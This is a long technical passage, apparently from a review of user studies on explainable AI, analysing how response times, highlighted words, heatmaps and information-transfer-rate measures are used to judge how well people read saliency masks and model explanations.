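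A few slow answers can noticeably raise the average. If one participant in 254 took three minutes over a real-valued mask, that answer would add about 0.6 seconds to the average. *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, a review of how economists use response times, attributes very short times to fast guesses and very long ones to bored participants who make little effort. Both seem likely in a survey that reached primary school children and random internet users.

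The median, the middle value when the times are in order, is much less sensitive to extremes than the mean. For times of 4, 6 and 36 seconds, the mean is 15.3 and the median is 6. Rousselet and Wilcox (2020), in *Reaction Times and other Skewed Distributions*, argue that the median better indicates where most of the observations are. However, in small samples from a skewed distribution, the median tends to be too high. Comparing the median of a few trials with the median of many can therefore show a difference that does not exist.

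Psychologists still disagree about how serious this bias is. According to *Another Warning About Median Reaction Time*, Rousselet and Wilcox accept that it can produce false positives when one condition has more trials than another, but they showed that a statistical correction can remove the bias. In the CGS-Mask test, the real-valued masks had twice as many questions as the binary one. But the bias would have been negligible in medians taken over all 254 participants, because the sample is so large.

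Another common remedy is to take the logarithm of each time, which reduces the influence of very long times. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is 9.5 seconds for the three times above. If the logarithms of the CGS-Mask times follow a bell curve, as those of response times often roughly do, the published figures imply medians of about 5.0 seconds for the binary mask and 15.1 seconds for the real-valued ones. Both medians are well below the means. Their ratio is still about three to one, so the main result holds even though skewness makes the exact averages less trustworthy.

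*To transform or not to transform* warns that routinely transforming response times can lead to wrong conclusions about theory. One reason is that logarithms turn differences into ratios. For example, if younger participants take 4 seconds for a binary mask and 12 for a real-valued one, while older participants take 10 and 30, the real-valued mask slows the younger group by 8 seconds and the older group by 20. On a log scale, the slowdown is the same because both groups take three times as long. Whether real-valued masks are especially hard for older people therefore depends on the scale, which the experimenter should choose before seeing the data.

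### Fast answers and right answers

Most people can answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which is called the speed-accuracy trade-off. If people answered faster but less accurately with one mask than with another, that mask might be easier to read, or they might have been more careless with it. Liesefeld and Janczyk (2022), in *Same same but different*, note that such trade-offs sometimes make it impossible to interpret either average times or accuracy unambiguously.

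In the CGS-Mask test, people were faster and more accurate with the binary mask, so a trade-off between speed and accuracy can't have produced its lead. The trade-off may well have made the lead in time look smaller than it was. For example, if the 21% who knew the answer for the real-valued masks took 45 seconds, and everyone else gave up and guessed after about 12, the average would still be around 19 seconds, far less than the time needed to read the mask properly.

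Many psychologists avoid this problem by timing only correct answers. *The Weapons Identification Task*, a review of the methods used with a common test of quick reactions, reports that every published experiment with that test does so. The experiments differ more in which extreme times they leave out. One kept only times between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, others dropped times more than 2.5 or 3 standard deviations from the average, and some set no limits.

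The published CGS-Mask averages appear to include all answers. Timing only the correct ones would have kept 217 answers for the binary mask and 206 for the real-valued masks. The two sets would not have been comparable, because on the simple model of guessing above, about 6% of the correct answers for the binary mask were lucky guesses, compared with about 49% for the real-valued masks.

The people left would also differ between the formats. Nearly everyone could answer correctly with the binary mask, while those who succeeded with decimals were probably better than average at arithmetic, and perhaps faster in general. Comparing each person's times only where they answered both formats correctly would remove this second problem but not the first. It would be best to report accuracy, the times of all answers and the times of correct answers side by side.

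Some researchers combine speed and accuracy in a single number. The oldest of these measures is the inverse efficiency score, which *On the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures when Speed-Accuracy Trade-off is Present* defines as

inverse efficiency = average time of correct answers / proportion of correct answers

The score divides the response time for correct answers by accuracy, so someone who takes 900 milliseconds and is right 90% of the time scores 1,000 milliseconds. Lower scores are better. Using the published average times in place of the times for correct answers, the binary mask scores 6.26 / 0.854, or about 7.3 seconds, and the real-valued masks score 19.22 / 0.406, or about 47 seconds. The real-valued masks' average time is about three times the binary mask's, but their score is more than six times as high because accuracy is also lower.

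But the score makes arbitrary assumptions about how to weigh speed against accuracy, as *Further Tests of the Utility of Integrated Speed-Accuracy Measures in Task Switching* points out. For example, a participant who always picks feature A after one second, without reading anything, would be right about 25% of the time over many questions and would score 4 seconds, which is better than the 7.3 seconds for the binary mask.

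Liesefeld and Janczyk recommend the balanced integration score to control for differences in the trade-off between speed and accuracy. It expresses average time and accuracy in standard deviations, so that neither dominates merely because its numbers are larger, and then subtracts time from accuracy. The score works poorly with a single question per format, because each participant's accuracy can only be 0% or 100%. The information transfer rate, which also combines speed and accuracy, divides the information in people's answers by the time they take.

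### Where the answer key comes from

The test counted an answer as correct if it named the feature with the largest row sum in the mask on the screen, regardless of what the model actually used. If a model based its predictions entirely on temperature, but a faulty mask showed one long strip in the heart-rate row, a participant who answered "heart rate" after five seconds would be scored as fast and correct despite having learned something false about the model. The test therefore measures how legible a mask is, as the paper intends, but gives no evidence about whether the mask is correct.

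The saliency maps that people read fastest may not be the most useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) includes a study of how well saliency maps helped people understand an image classifier's strategy. The study found no trend linking response time with usefulness.

Saliency, an early method that scores each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to it would affect the prediction, was the least useful method on one set of images and the most useful on another. It tends to break up a large important area into many small patches, so people may not be able to tell whether the model relies on the whole area or on details within it. It was the best method on photographs of leaves, where fine details mattered. Grad-CAM's blurry maps were too coarse to show those details, and people seemed to need more time with the maps.

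Something similar may apply to strips. If a model reacts to a fever that lasts six hours, an unbroken strip is easy to read and describes the fever well. If it reacts to three separate spikes, a strip covering all of them would be just as easy to read but would hide the pattern the model used.

### What a threshold loses

A binary mask can also lead a careful reader to the wrong feature even when the real-valued mask it was made from is correct. In this invented example, feature A has a moderate score at six time steps and feature B has a high score at four.

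| Feature | Scores | Real-valued row sum | Row sum after a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 at six steps, 0 at the other four | 3.3 | 6 |
| B | 0.95 at four steps, 0 at the other six | 3.8 | 4 |
| C | 0 throughout | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 throughout | 0 | 0 |

B is the most important feature according to the real-valued scores. The threshold turns every 0.55 and every 0.95 into a 1, so A then scores 6 and B scores 4. A participant who sees the binary mask and quickly answers "A" is correct according to that mask's answer key, even though the original scores rank A below B.

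In the earlier hospital example, blood pressure lost its lead because most of its scores fell below the threshold. Here, all the scores that matter are above the threshold, but the binary mask discards how far above it they are. Suppose A scores a at m steps and B scores b at n steps, and both scores pass the threshold. The binary mask ranks A higher if m is larger than n, while the real-valued mask ranks B higher if nb is larger than ma. When A has more steps, the two masks therefore disagree if b/a is larger than m/n. In the example, b/a is 1.73 and m/n is 1.5, so they disagree. If A had scored 0.65 instead of 0.55, its row sum would have been 3.9, and both masks would have ranked it first.

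The result also depends on the threshold. With any threshold up to 0.55, A wins by 6 to 4. With a threshold between 0.55 and 0.95, A has no 1s left and B wins by 4 to 0. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1, as Lu and colleagues do in their tests on invented data, recovers the original row sums of 3.3 for A and 3.8 for B.

CGS-Mask applies no threshold, but it also can't show that one hour matters more than another when both have a 1. Real-valued scores can still give the wrong answer, because summing them assumes that the effects of different hours add up, while a model may respond only when several high readings occur together. Finding out whether A or B matters more requires changing the inputs and observing the model's predictions.

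An experiment can detect the information that a threshold removes only if it scores both formats against the same answer key. Suppose 85.4% of participants, the same share as in Q2, read the example's binary mask correctly and answer "A". Their accuracy is 85.4% by the binary mask's key, but at most 14.6%, well below chance, by the real-valued key, where the answer is "B".

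## How people misread the importance a mask shows

In the timed test of CGS-Mask, people had to compare sums, which most readers of a saliency mask never do. They look at a shaded word or a patch of colour and form an impression of how much it mattered to the model. The length of a word, the words next to it and the style of the drawing can all change this impression, so two masks with the same scores may leave people with different beliefs about the model.

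### Rating a coloured word

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences from online reviews. Participants believed a model was judging whether each sentence was positive or negative. The words had red backgrounds, and a stronger red meant a higher score. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very).

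In fact, the colours showed random scores rather than a model's output, and the scores differed for each participant. A real model might rely more on long words, and people would then be right to rate them higher. With random scores, long words are no redder on average than short ones, so a higher rating for long words must come from how people read the mask.

No single rating is right or wrong, since nobody can say whether a score of 0.6 deserves a 4 or a 5. But words with the same score should get the same rating on average. The researchers looked for anything that broke this rule, using an ordinal generalised additive mixed model. In simplified form, it is

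impression = f₁(score) + f₂(word length) + f₃(sentence length) + … + participant + noise

Each f is a smooth curve fitted to the data, so an effect can rise and then fall. The participant term allows for people who give high ratings to everything. Six cut points, which in this experiment were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.10 and 9.22, then turn the impression into a rating. An impression of 4 produces a rating of 4, and one between 5.15 and 7.10 produces a 5.

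The score had by far the largest effect, so people did mostly read the colours. But five other things also shifted their ratings:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters. Every letter had the same width on the screen, so an eight-letter word had twice the red area of a four-letter one. Beyond eight letters the ratings fell again, which area can't explain.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
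- Ratings rose during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence.
- Words with strongly positive or negative meanings got higher ratings than neutral ones.
- The same red got a higher rating when it was among the strongest in its sentence.

Some of these shifts may not be misreadings. One participant gave a full stop a 3 "even though the AI coded it as red color", having seen the colour correctly but not believing a full stop could matter so much. Participants were asked what was important to the model, so their answers combine what they saw in the mask with what they found plausible. Emotional words probably affected the answers more through plausibility, and word length more through vision. Asking people to estimate the score itself would have separated these influences.

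A second experiment, with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, again found effects of word length, sentence length and time in the session. It also gives a few effects as single numbers, which can be converted with the cut points into steps on the rating scale, each about 1.7 units of impression wide. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, or about a quarter of a step. Writing the whole word in capitals added 1.91 units, or about one step, though the margin of error runs from almost nothing to more than two steps.

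### Bar charts and corrected colours

In a third experiment, Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies on 60 new people. This time the scores came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's sensitivity to each word while the input changes from a blank to the real sentence. Each person saw 50 sentences with ordinary red shading, 50 with a bar for each word and 50 with corrected shading.

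The bars were equally wide for every word, and their heights were drawn on a scale from 0 to 1 with both ends visible. They removed the effect of word length, which supports the idea that coloured area had caused that effect. They did not remove the effect of a word's rank within its sentence, although the researchers had expected the fixed scale to do so. The bars also lowered ratings overall by 0.60 units of impression, or about 0.4 of a rating step in this experiment. The bars and the ordinary shading showed the same scores, so this shift came entirely from how the scores were drawn.

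The corrected shading used the statistical model from the first experiment. For each word, the model predicted how important it would look in its sentence and how important the same score would look in a neutral reference context. An algorithm made the red paler if the word would look more important in its sentence than in the reference context, and made it stronger if the word would look less important. Changing one word's colour alters the ranks of the others, so the algorithm adjusted the whole sentence many times, in smaller and smaller steps. In the published examples, it removed between 76% and 100% of the distortion that the model predicted.

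The corrected shading did much less for real readers. Word length still affected ratings, though the curve had a different shape. Sentence length and emotional meaning had significant effects with the corrected shading but not with the ordinary one. Ratings also rose by 1.11 units, or about 0.7 of a step. The drift over the session was not significant with the corrected shading, which the researchers count as a success, but in this experiment it was not significant with ordinary shading either (p = 0.26).

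The choice of reference may have partly caused the problem. It was an imaginary word of 24.6 letters, but the researchers had fitted the model only to words of fewer than 20 letters, so every correction depended on a prediction outside the range of the data.

### The influence of neighbouring words

A mask scores "New" and "York" separately, but readers may treat "New York" as one unit. Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using the same rating task and 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed answers from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw scores from SHAP, a method that averages a word's effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other words.

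Two neighbouring words counted as a phrase if they belonged together grammatically and often occurred together. When the scores were random, people rated a word's importance closer to the score of its left neighbour in the same phrase. For example, a strongly coloured "New" made a moderately coloured "York" seem more important. This effect is called assimilation. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, called contrast, so "York" seemed less important next to a strongly coloured but unrelated word.

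The details are less certain. With random scores, assimilation from the left was significant at p = 0.038, and the right neighbour in a phrase had no detectable effect. With SHAP scores, only the right neighbour in a phrase had a significant effect, which was assimilation for words with low scores and contrast for words with medium scores. Jacovi and colleagues suspect the results differ because the SHAP scores of neighbouring words depend on each other. The smaller group may also have been too small to show the other effects.

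The follow-up also repeated the tests of the earlier factors. Here are the results of all five experiments, with the ordinary shading:

| Significant effect on ratings? | English reviews, random scores | German, random scores | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random scores | Wikipedia, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 | 64 | 36 |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
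| Time in the session | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank of the score in its sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

With so many factors tested, a few would be significant by chance. Word length is the only one of these four that was significant every time, in two languages and with three sources of scores. The effect of sentence length looks doubtful, or at least specific to certain texts.

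### Fitting a mask to an object

In their graphical perception study with photographs, Zhao and colleagues directly varied how the mask was drawn, using nine drawings with different settings. Participants decided which drawing captured the object using three criteria: the highlighting should cover most of the object, stay mostly within it, and include its most characteristic parts. Everyone first had to pass a short test on four clear cases.

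The study counted how many drawings each person accepted, which shows how lenient people are with each style. It has no accuracy score because the main trials had no right answers. The researchers also recorded the time for each trial, but their analysis is about which drawings people chose. The closest thing to a measure of ease is a questionnaire on mental effort, where contours scored 5.6 and heatmaps 4.97.

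Drawing style had a significant effect only in combination with other factors, such as how well the map fitted the object. People accepted more drawings when the map was too large for the object (3.59 on average) than when it was too small (2.41). Of the maps that were too large, they accepted 4.24 contour drawings, 3.90 heatmaps and only 2.63 binary masks. As with the polar bear, shading probably let them ignore the extra area.

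People's preferences also depended on the threshold. They preferred low thresholds, which enlarge the highlighted region, when a map was too small for the object, and higher thresholds, which shrink the region, when the map was too large. An experimenter who uses the same threshold for all methods may therefore unintentionally favour one of them. A low threshold favours a method whose maps are too small, and a high one favours a method whose maps are too large.

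People also accepted fewer drawings when the scores were scattered, especially when the map was too large for the object. In those cases the nine settings produced very different drawings, few of which fitted the object. Surprisingly, people accepted more drawings for objects with complicated outlines than for those with simple ones.

### Backgrounds and colour scales

Changing the background of a saliency map can alter people's confidence in a system. In *Designing for Confidence*, Karran, Demazure and colleagues (2022) showed 206 people a photograph, an image classifier's label for it and a saliency map. The map was a cloud of points, a heatmap or an outline, shown over the photograph or on a black background. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that the system would correctly identify a second, similar picture.

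Average confidence was 5.01 when the map was laid over the photograph and 4.55 when it was on black, although the photograph was on the screen in both cases. Confidence was 0.98 points higher when the system had labelled the first picture correctly than when it had not, so the background alone had almost half the effect of a correct label.

The points and the outlines both came from integrated gradients, so comparing them tests the effect of how the mask is drawn. On black, the points scored 0.22 higher than the outlines, but on the photograph the difference was only 0.01. The points on black also scored 0.19 higher than the heatmaps, but the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, so this experiment can't show whether the drawing, the method or both caused that difference.

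Results on the choice of colours are less clear. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, asked 455 people to judge from heatmaps whether a classifier's predictions were correct. Each person saw three colour scales, including Cividis, which was designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies. Accuracy averaged 51.4%, close to chance, and the researchers found no significant difference between the scales. But people could hardly do the task at all, so a better colour scale had little opportunity to help them.

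Their participants tended to say that a prediction was correct whether it was or not, accepting about 70% of the correct ones and 67% of the wrong ones. In her review, Müller also found that saliency maps led people to infer that the AI was right.

The colours did affect how the task felt. The 78 people who reported a visual impairment, most of them colour-blind, found the heatmaps less efficient to use than the other participants did. The gap was larger with Cividis, a colour scale designed to be accessible (effect size 0.52), than with an ordinary blue-white-red scale (0.25). An accessible design can therefore fail the people it is meant to help, although the group was small and its impairments varied.

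There may be no colour scale that suits every mask. *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* (2026), a critique of research on how people read charts, describes an experiment in which participants looked for differences between plots. They were most accurate with a plain blue scale when the difference was a small bean-shaped feature, and with a rainbow scale when it lay in the overall distribution, even though the task and type of data were the same. If this carries over to saliency maps, a method that marks small details would look better in different colours from one that marks broad regions.

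### Separating the method from the drawing

A study that shows one method as a binary mask and another as a heatmap varies two things at once. The cleanest solution is to draw every method in every style. In this invented example, the percentages are correct answers:

| | Binary mask | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 80% | 60% |
| Method B | 75% | 55% |

An experimenter who tested only A's binary mask and B's heatmap would report a lead of 25 percentage points for A. The full table shows that 20 of those points come from how the masks are drawn and 5 from the method.

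The two effects are not always additive. In Zhao and colleagues' data, raising the overlap between map and object from 0.1 to 0.4 would add about 2.4 accepted heatmaps but only 1.3 accepted binary masks. A method with better-fitting maps would therefore have nearly twice the lead if the experimenter chose heatmaps instead of binary masks. The study should then report the lead for each style, not just an average.

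Using one style throughout takes less work, but some masks can still look stronger than others on the same colour scale. If one method gives a few cells very high scores and all the others low ones, its heatmap will be almost entirely dark. Replacing each score with its rank solves this because each shade then appears equally often in every mask, but readers can no longer see how much more important one cell is than another. Binary masks can be matched by highlighting an area of the same size for every method. Testing more than one size is still worthwhile, since the best threshold depends on the map.

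Random masks in each style provide another check. If people rate a random heatmap higher than a random binary mask, the style must be responsible, because neither mask contains any information about a model. Experimenters can also mark a few places where they know the score and ask participants to estimate it. If people underestimate the scores in one method's masks, a low rating for that method may reflect how they read the drawing rather than the scores the method computed.

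For some methods, a test can't fully separate the effect of where the mask places importance from the effect of its shading. CGS-Mask produces only 0s and 1s, so a heatmap of its output has two colours and no shading. The other methods' masks can be made binary, but this discards part of what the methods compute. A fair test would therefore compare CGS-Mask with binary versions of the other masks that highlight the same number of cells, and then compare each binary version with its real-valued original. The first comparison would test where the methods place importance, and the second would test how much the shading helps or hurts readers.

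## Highlighted words: measuring speed and accuracy together

An experimenter can give people a task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and check whether coloured words make them faster and more accurate, rather than asking how important each word looks. Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, combined speed and accuracy in one number, the information transfer rate. They treat a high rate as a sign that people intuitively understand the model. The rate shows whether highlights make people more productive, but people can also score well by picking up the model's answer without learning how the model works.

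### Three yellow words

Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, labelled 1,024 film reviews as positive or negative and sorted book descriptions into nine categories. For each task, Schmidt and Biessmann had trained a simple model that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights. The models correctly classified about 87% of reviews and 86% of books outside their training data. The workers never saw a model or its predictions.

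Nine workers labelled each text. Each worker was randomly assigned to see the text either without highlights or with three words highlighted in yellow, chosen by one of two methods, LIME or COVAR. LIME deletes random words from the text 2,500 times and measures how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results and picks the words with the largest weights. COVAR uses the whole collection of texts. If reviews containing "hilarious" usually get a positive prediction, COVAR tends to highlight that word in any review that the model classifies as positive. COVAR took 0.014 seconds per text and LIME took 0.75 seconds.

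| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, correct answers | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Reviews, average time | 8.91 s | 7.18 s | 6.66 s |
| Books, correct answers | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Books, average time | 8.67 s | 8.10 s | 8.12 s |

The differences in accuracy and time were statistically significant in both tasks. People were faster and more accurate with highlights, so neither gain came at the expense of the other. The gains on books were smaller and uneven. In one category COVAR raised accuracy from 39.9% to 54.9%, while in another LIME lowered it from 85.3% to 83.8%.

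The reviews were 400 to 1,000 characters long (very roughly 70 to 180 words). At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, even the shortest would take about 17 seconds to read. Workers who answered in nine seconds must have been skimming, and three well-chosen words greatly help someone who skims.

### Bits per second

The information transfer rate is

rate = I(answers, predictions) / t

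where t is the average response time and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the workers' answers reveal about the model's predictions. With h for a worker's answer and m for the model's prediction, it is

I = Σ p(h, m) log₂ [ p(h, m) / ( p(h) p(m) ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of answer and prediction. Suppose both are positive half the time and they match on 80% of reviews. Each kind of match then has a probability of 0.4 and each kind of mismatch 0.1, while p(h) p(m) is always 0.25. The mutual information is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4, or about 0.28 bits. If people take 8 seconds per review, the rate is 0.035 bits per second.

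Schmidt and Biessmann also calculated the rate with the true labels in place of the predictions, as a measure of productivity.

| Rate in bits per second | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, against the model's predictions | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Reviews, against the true labels | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |
| Books, against the model's predictions | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
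| Books, against the true labels | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |

On reviews, COVAR more than tripled the rate measured against the predictions and more than doubled the rate measured against the true labels. On books, it raised the two rates by 21% and 19%, respectively.

Schmidt and Biessmann hope that the unit will make results easier to compare across tasks, but differences in the number of possible answers complicate the comparison. Without highlights, the rate was almost eight times as high for books as for reviews, although people were less accurate on books. A correct choice among the nine book categories can carry up to 3.17 bits, while a choice between the two review categories can carry at most 1.

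Unlike the inverse efficiency score, the rate does not reward fast guessing. Someone who answers "positive" to every review scores zero, because their answers carry no information about the reviews. Liesefeld, Christie and Janczyk (2026), in *Telephone Games*, conclude from recent validation studies that the inverse efficiency score serves none of its main purposes well.

But dividing by time also fixes a trade-off between speed and accuracy that may not suit the task. With two equally likely answers, a person who takes 1 second and is right 60% of the time scores 0.029 bits per second, while a person who takes 30 seconds and is right 95% of the time scores 0.024. The faster person scores higher even if the task is reading X-rays, for which almost everyone would prefer the more accurate person.

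Mutual information also treats all errors alike. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) instead use a utility function, which assigns a score to each combination of decision and true state. In their medical example, a biopsy scores 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and not doing a biopsy scores a fixed amount in between. An explanation's value is how much it raises the average score. This takes more work to set up, because somebody has to decide how bad each mistake is.

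### The trust coefficient

A mask can make people agree with a model even when the model is wrong. To detect this, Schmidt and Biessmann divide the rate measured against the model's predictions by the rate measured against the true labels. They call the result the trust coefficient and read a value above 1 as a sign that people trust the model too much.

| Trust coefficient | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
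|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |
| Books | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |

The coefficient is a ratio of two amounts of mutual information, because both rates are divided by the same average time, which cancels. It therefore does not reflect how long people take to decide, contrary to the paper's claim.

A coefficient of 1 is not a natural dividing line either. Suppose a model is right on 87% of reviews, positive and negative reviews are equally common, and the errors are spread evenly. A person who always gives the true label then has a coefficient of 0.44, and one who always copies the model has 2.26. Someone who is right 78% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to the model's, has about 0.53. The measured value without highlights, 0.713, is higher, presumably because some reviews are hard for both people and models. LIME's 0.961 is below 1 but well above the value without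 highlights, so LIME probably pulled people towards the model too.

The published rates provide a rough estimate of how strong this pull was. Multiplying each rate by the average time gives the mutual information between people's answers and the model's predictions, about 0.18 bits without highlights and 0.48 bits with COVAR. If mismatches were evenly spread, people agreed with the model on about 74% of reviews without highlights and 88% with COVAR. Their accuracy was 78% without highlights and 84.5% with COVAR.

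Agreement and accuracy can differ only on the reviews that the model got wrong, about 13% of the total. Without highlights, agreement was about 4 points lower than accuracy, so people correctly answered about 65% of those reviews. With COVAR, agreement was about 3.5 points higher than accuracy, so they correctly answered about 37%. On the reviews that the model got right, accuracy rose from about 80% without highlights to about 92% with COVAR.

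These figures are estimates because accuracy was not published separately for the model's correct and incorrect predictions. Still, they suggest that COVAR helped people overall by steering them towards the predictions of a model that was more accurate than they were. It highlighted words that go with the predicted label, so a worker who saw "hilarious" and "fun" in yellow could guess the answer without reading the rest. If the model had misread a sarcastic review, the same words would have misled the worker.

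### A rate for the CGS-Mask timings

The CGS-Mask survey also measured speed and accuracy, so it is tempting to convert its results into bits per second. Research on brain–computer interfaces, where people select letters with their brain signals, has a standard formula that needs only the accuracy P and the number of options N. As *Near-optimal P300 speller performance using large language models* (2026) gives it, the information per selection is

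B = log₂ N + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂ [ (1 − P) / (N − 1) ]

The participants chose among four features, so log₂ N is 2. For the binary mask, P is 0.854:

- P log₂ P = 0.854 × (−0.228) = −0.194
- (1 − P) log₂ [ (1 − P) / 3 ] = 0.146 × log₂ 0.0487 = −0.637
- B = 2 − 0.194 − 0.637 = 1.169 bits

Dividing by 6.26 seconds gives about 0.19 bits per second. For the real-valued masks, P is 0.406:

- P log₂ P = 0.406 × (−1.300) = −0.528
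- (1 − P) log₂ [ (1 − P) / 3 ] = 0.594 × log₂ 0.198 = −1.388
- B = 2 − 0.528 − 1.388 = 0.084 bits

Dividing by 19.22 seconds gives about 0.004 bits per second. On this calculation, the binary mask transfers information more than 40 times as fast.

The survey cannot support that figure. The formula assumes that all four answers are equally likely to be correct, but Lu and colleagues used a single binary mask, so the same feature was correct for everyone. If y is that feature, then p(y) is 1 and p(h, y) equals p(h) for every answer h. Each logarithm in the mutual information is therefore log₂ 1, or 0, and the sum is 0. The answers carry no information about which feature was correct because it was the same in every trial. The two real-valued masks could yield at most 1 bit, and 0 bits if they had the same correct answer.

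The formula also assumes that people who make a mistake are equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. In the survey, they probably tended to pick the row with the second-largest sum. *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* explains that these assumptions greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but that violating them can produce unexpected results. *Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* describes a case in which two people type the same text without errors and the slower one has the higher rate.

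For the book task, with 61.7% accuracy and nine options, the formula gives 0.12 bits per second, but the measured rate against the true labels was 0.165. The measured rate was higher because workers who were wrong tended to confuse particular categories, so even their wrong answers carried some information.

Lu and colleagues could have avoided the problem with one binary mask by shuffling its rows for each participant. The correct answer would then have been A for some people and B, C or D for others, with no change in difficulty.

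### Random highlights as a control

Schmidt and Biessmann highlighted randomly chosen words as a control in a separate experiment with books. The information transfer rate was 4.5% lower than without highlights, so highlighting alone does not seem to explain the gains from LIME and COVAR.

The trust coefficient was 0.946 without highlights and 0.673 with random words, which is hard to reconcile with the 4.5% drop. The coefficient is the ratio of the two rates, and it fell by 29%, so they cannot both have dropped by 4.5%. If the 4.5% refers to the rate against the model's predictions, the rate against the true labels must have been about a third higher with random words than without highlights, and random words are unlikely to help people that much. The workers or texts may have differed between the two experiments, which is a good reason to include the random condition in the main experiment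 and assign people to it randomly.

A random mask should also look like a real one. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) used random masks as a control for tweets, which averaged 14 to 15 words. The real explanations highlighted the four most decisive words, and the random ones highlighted any four words in the tweet. This control matches the number of highlighted words, but a random draw will often include "the" or "of". Schmidt and Biessmann's models ignored such words, so the real highlights were unlikely to fall on them. A participant who sees "of" in yellow may soon decide to ignore the colours. A stricter control would draw only from words that a real mask could plausibly highlight.

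*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) studied how people detect deceptive texts. Participants saw a machine's prediction, in some conditions with highlighted words. Even random highlights significantly increased how much they trusted the prediction, and real highlights increased it more, to 78.7%.

Another option is to show a real explanation, but from a different case. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) did this with written explanations of a model's predictions. Participants judged how large the model's error was, and some read the explanation for a different prediction. Accuracy was 45.0% with no explanation, 47.9% with the right one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, and the differences were not significant. Confidence was significantly higher with the right explanation than with none, and the mismatched explanation raised it almost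 as much (p = 0.051).

Mismatched explanations have the same style and length as real ones, so people cannot dismiss them at a glance. With the hospital data, an experimenter could show one patient's mask on another patient's record, since every record has the same grid, but highlighted words cannot be transferred between texts so easily.

### Readers who take their time

*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) also used the information transfer rate, but with BERT, a neural language model that takes each word's context into account. Participants labelled 50 film reviews as positive or negative, or 50 Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral. They saw either plain text or text with a tenth of it highlighted by SHAP, as single words or whole sentences. The study calculated the rates by comparing participants' labels with the true labels.

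| | Plain text | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, correct answers | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Reviews, time for all 50 | 2,111 s | 2,084 s | 2,104 s |
| Reviews, rate | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia, correct answers | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Wikipedia, time for all 50 | 2,292 s | 3,134 s | 2,047 s |
| Wikipedia, rate | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |

Highlighted words roughly halved the rate in both tasks. They made people less accurate on reviews and slower on Wikipedia articles. Highlighted sentences did better than highlighted words, but on reviews they were no better than plain text.

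The results differ from those of the earlier experiment even though both used film reviews from the same website. One likely reason is that Zafar and colleagues' participants read more carefully. They spent about 42 seconds on each review and were right 87% of the time without help. Schmidt and Biessmann's workers spent nine seconds and were right 78% of the time. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader gains nothing from an explanation computed from the input and the prediction, because it adds no information to them. Highlights can help only people who miss something in the text, and those who read the whole review miss less. The two experiments also differed in the model, the method and the number of highlighted words, so this reason remains a guess. Zafar and colleagues suggest that task difficulty matters, since sentences helped only on the harder Wikipedia articles.

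Each participant labelled 50 texts and, judging by the number of labels, each condition had only 12 to 15 participants. Accuracy differed significantly between the three conditions for reviews (p = 0.001) but not for Wikipedia articles (p = 0.19). The direct comparison of words with sentences was not significant after correction in either task, although Zafar and colleagues describe sentences as significantly better. Their test also treats 50 labels from one person as if they came from 50 people.

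Small samples also inflate the rate, because mutual information is never negative and chance matches can only push it up. A person who guesses on 50 two-way questions will score about 0.014 bits per question on average instead of zero. This bias hardly matters for the reviews, but it makes up a noticeable part of the total on the Wikipedia articles, where people were right only slightly more than 60% of the time. Zafar and colleagues used a software function that works with natural logarithms, so their figures are probably in nats, and multiplying them by 1.44 would give bits.

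### Shading by attention

In *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* (2023), Bhan, Achache and colleagues judged Schmidt and Biessmann's statistical analysis too limited to support their conclusions. Bhan's team ran a similar test under closer supervision, with 100 employees of one data science consulting firm. Participants sat in a quiet room, up to three at a time, and each labelled 100 texts by pressing one of two keys.

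The purpose was to evaluate CLS-A, which scores words using the model's attention weights. These weights determine how much the model draws on each word when it processes another part of the text. Models like BERT put a special marker at the start of a text and base the classification on it. For each word, CLS-A takes the last layer's attention weights between the marker and that word and averages them over the layer's parallel attention units. The model has already computed these weights, so producing the mask takes almost no extra computation.

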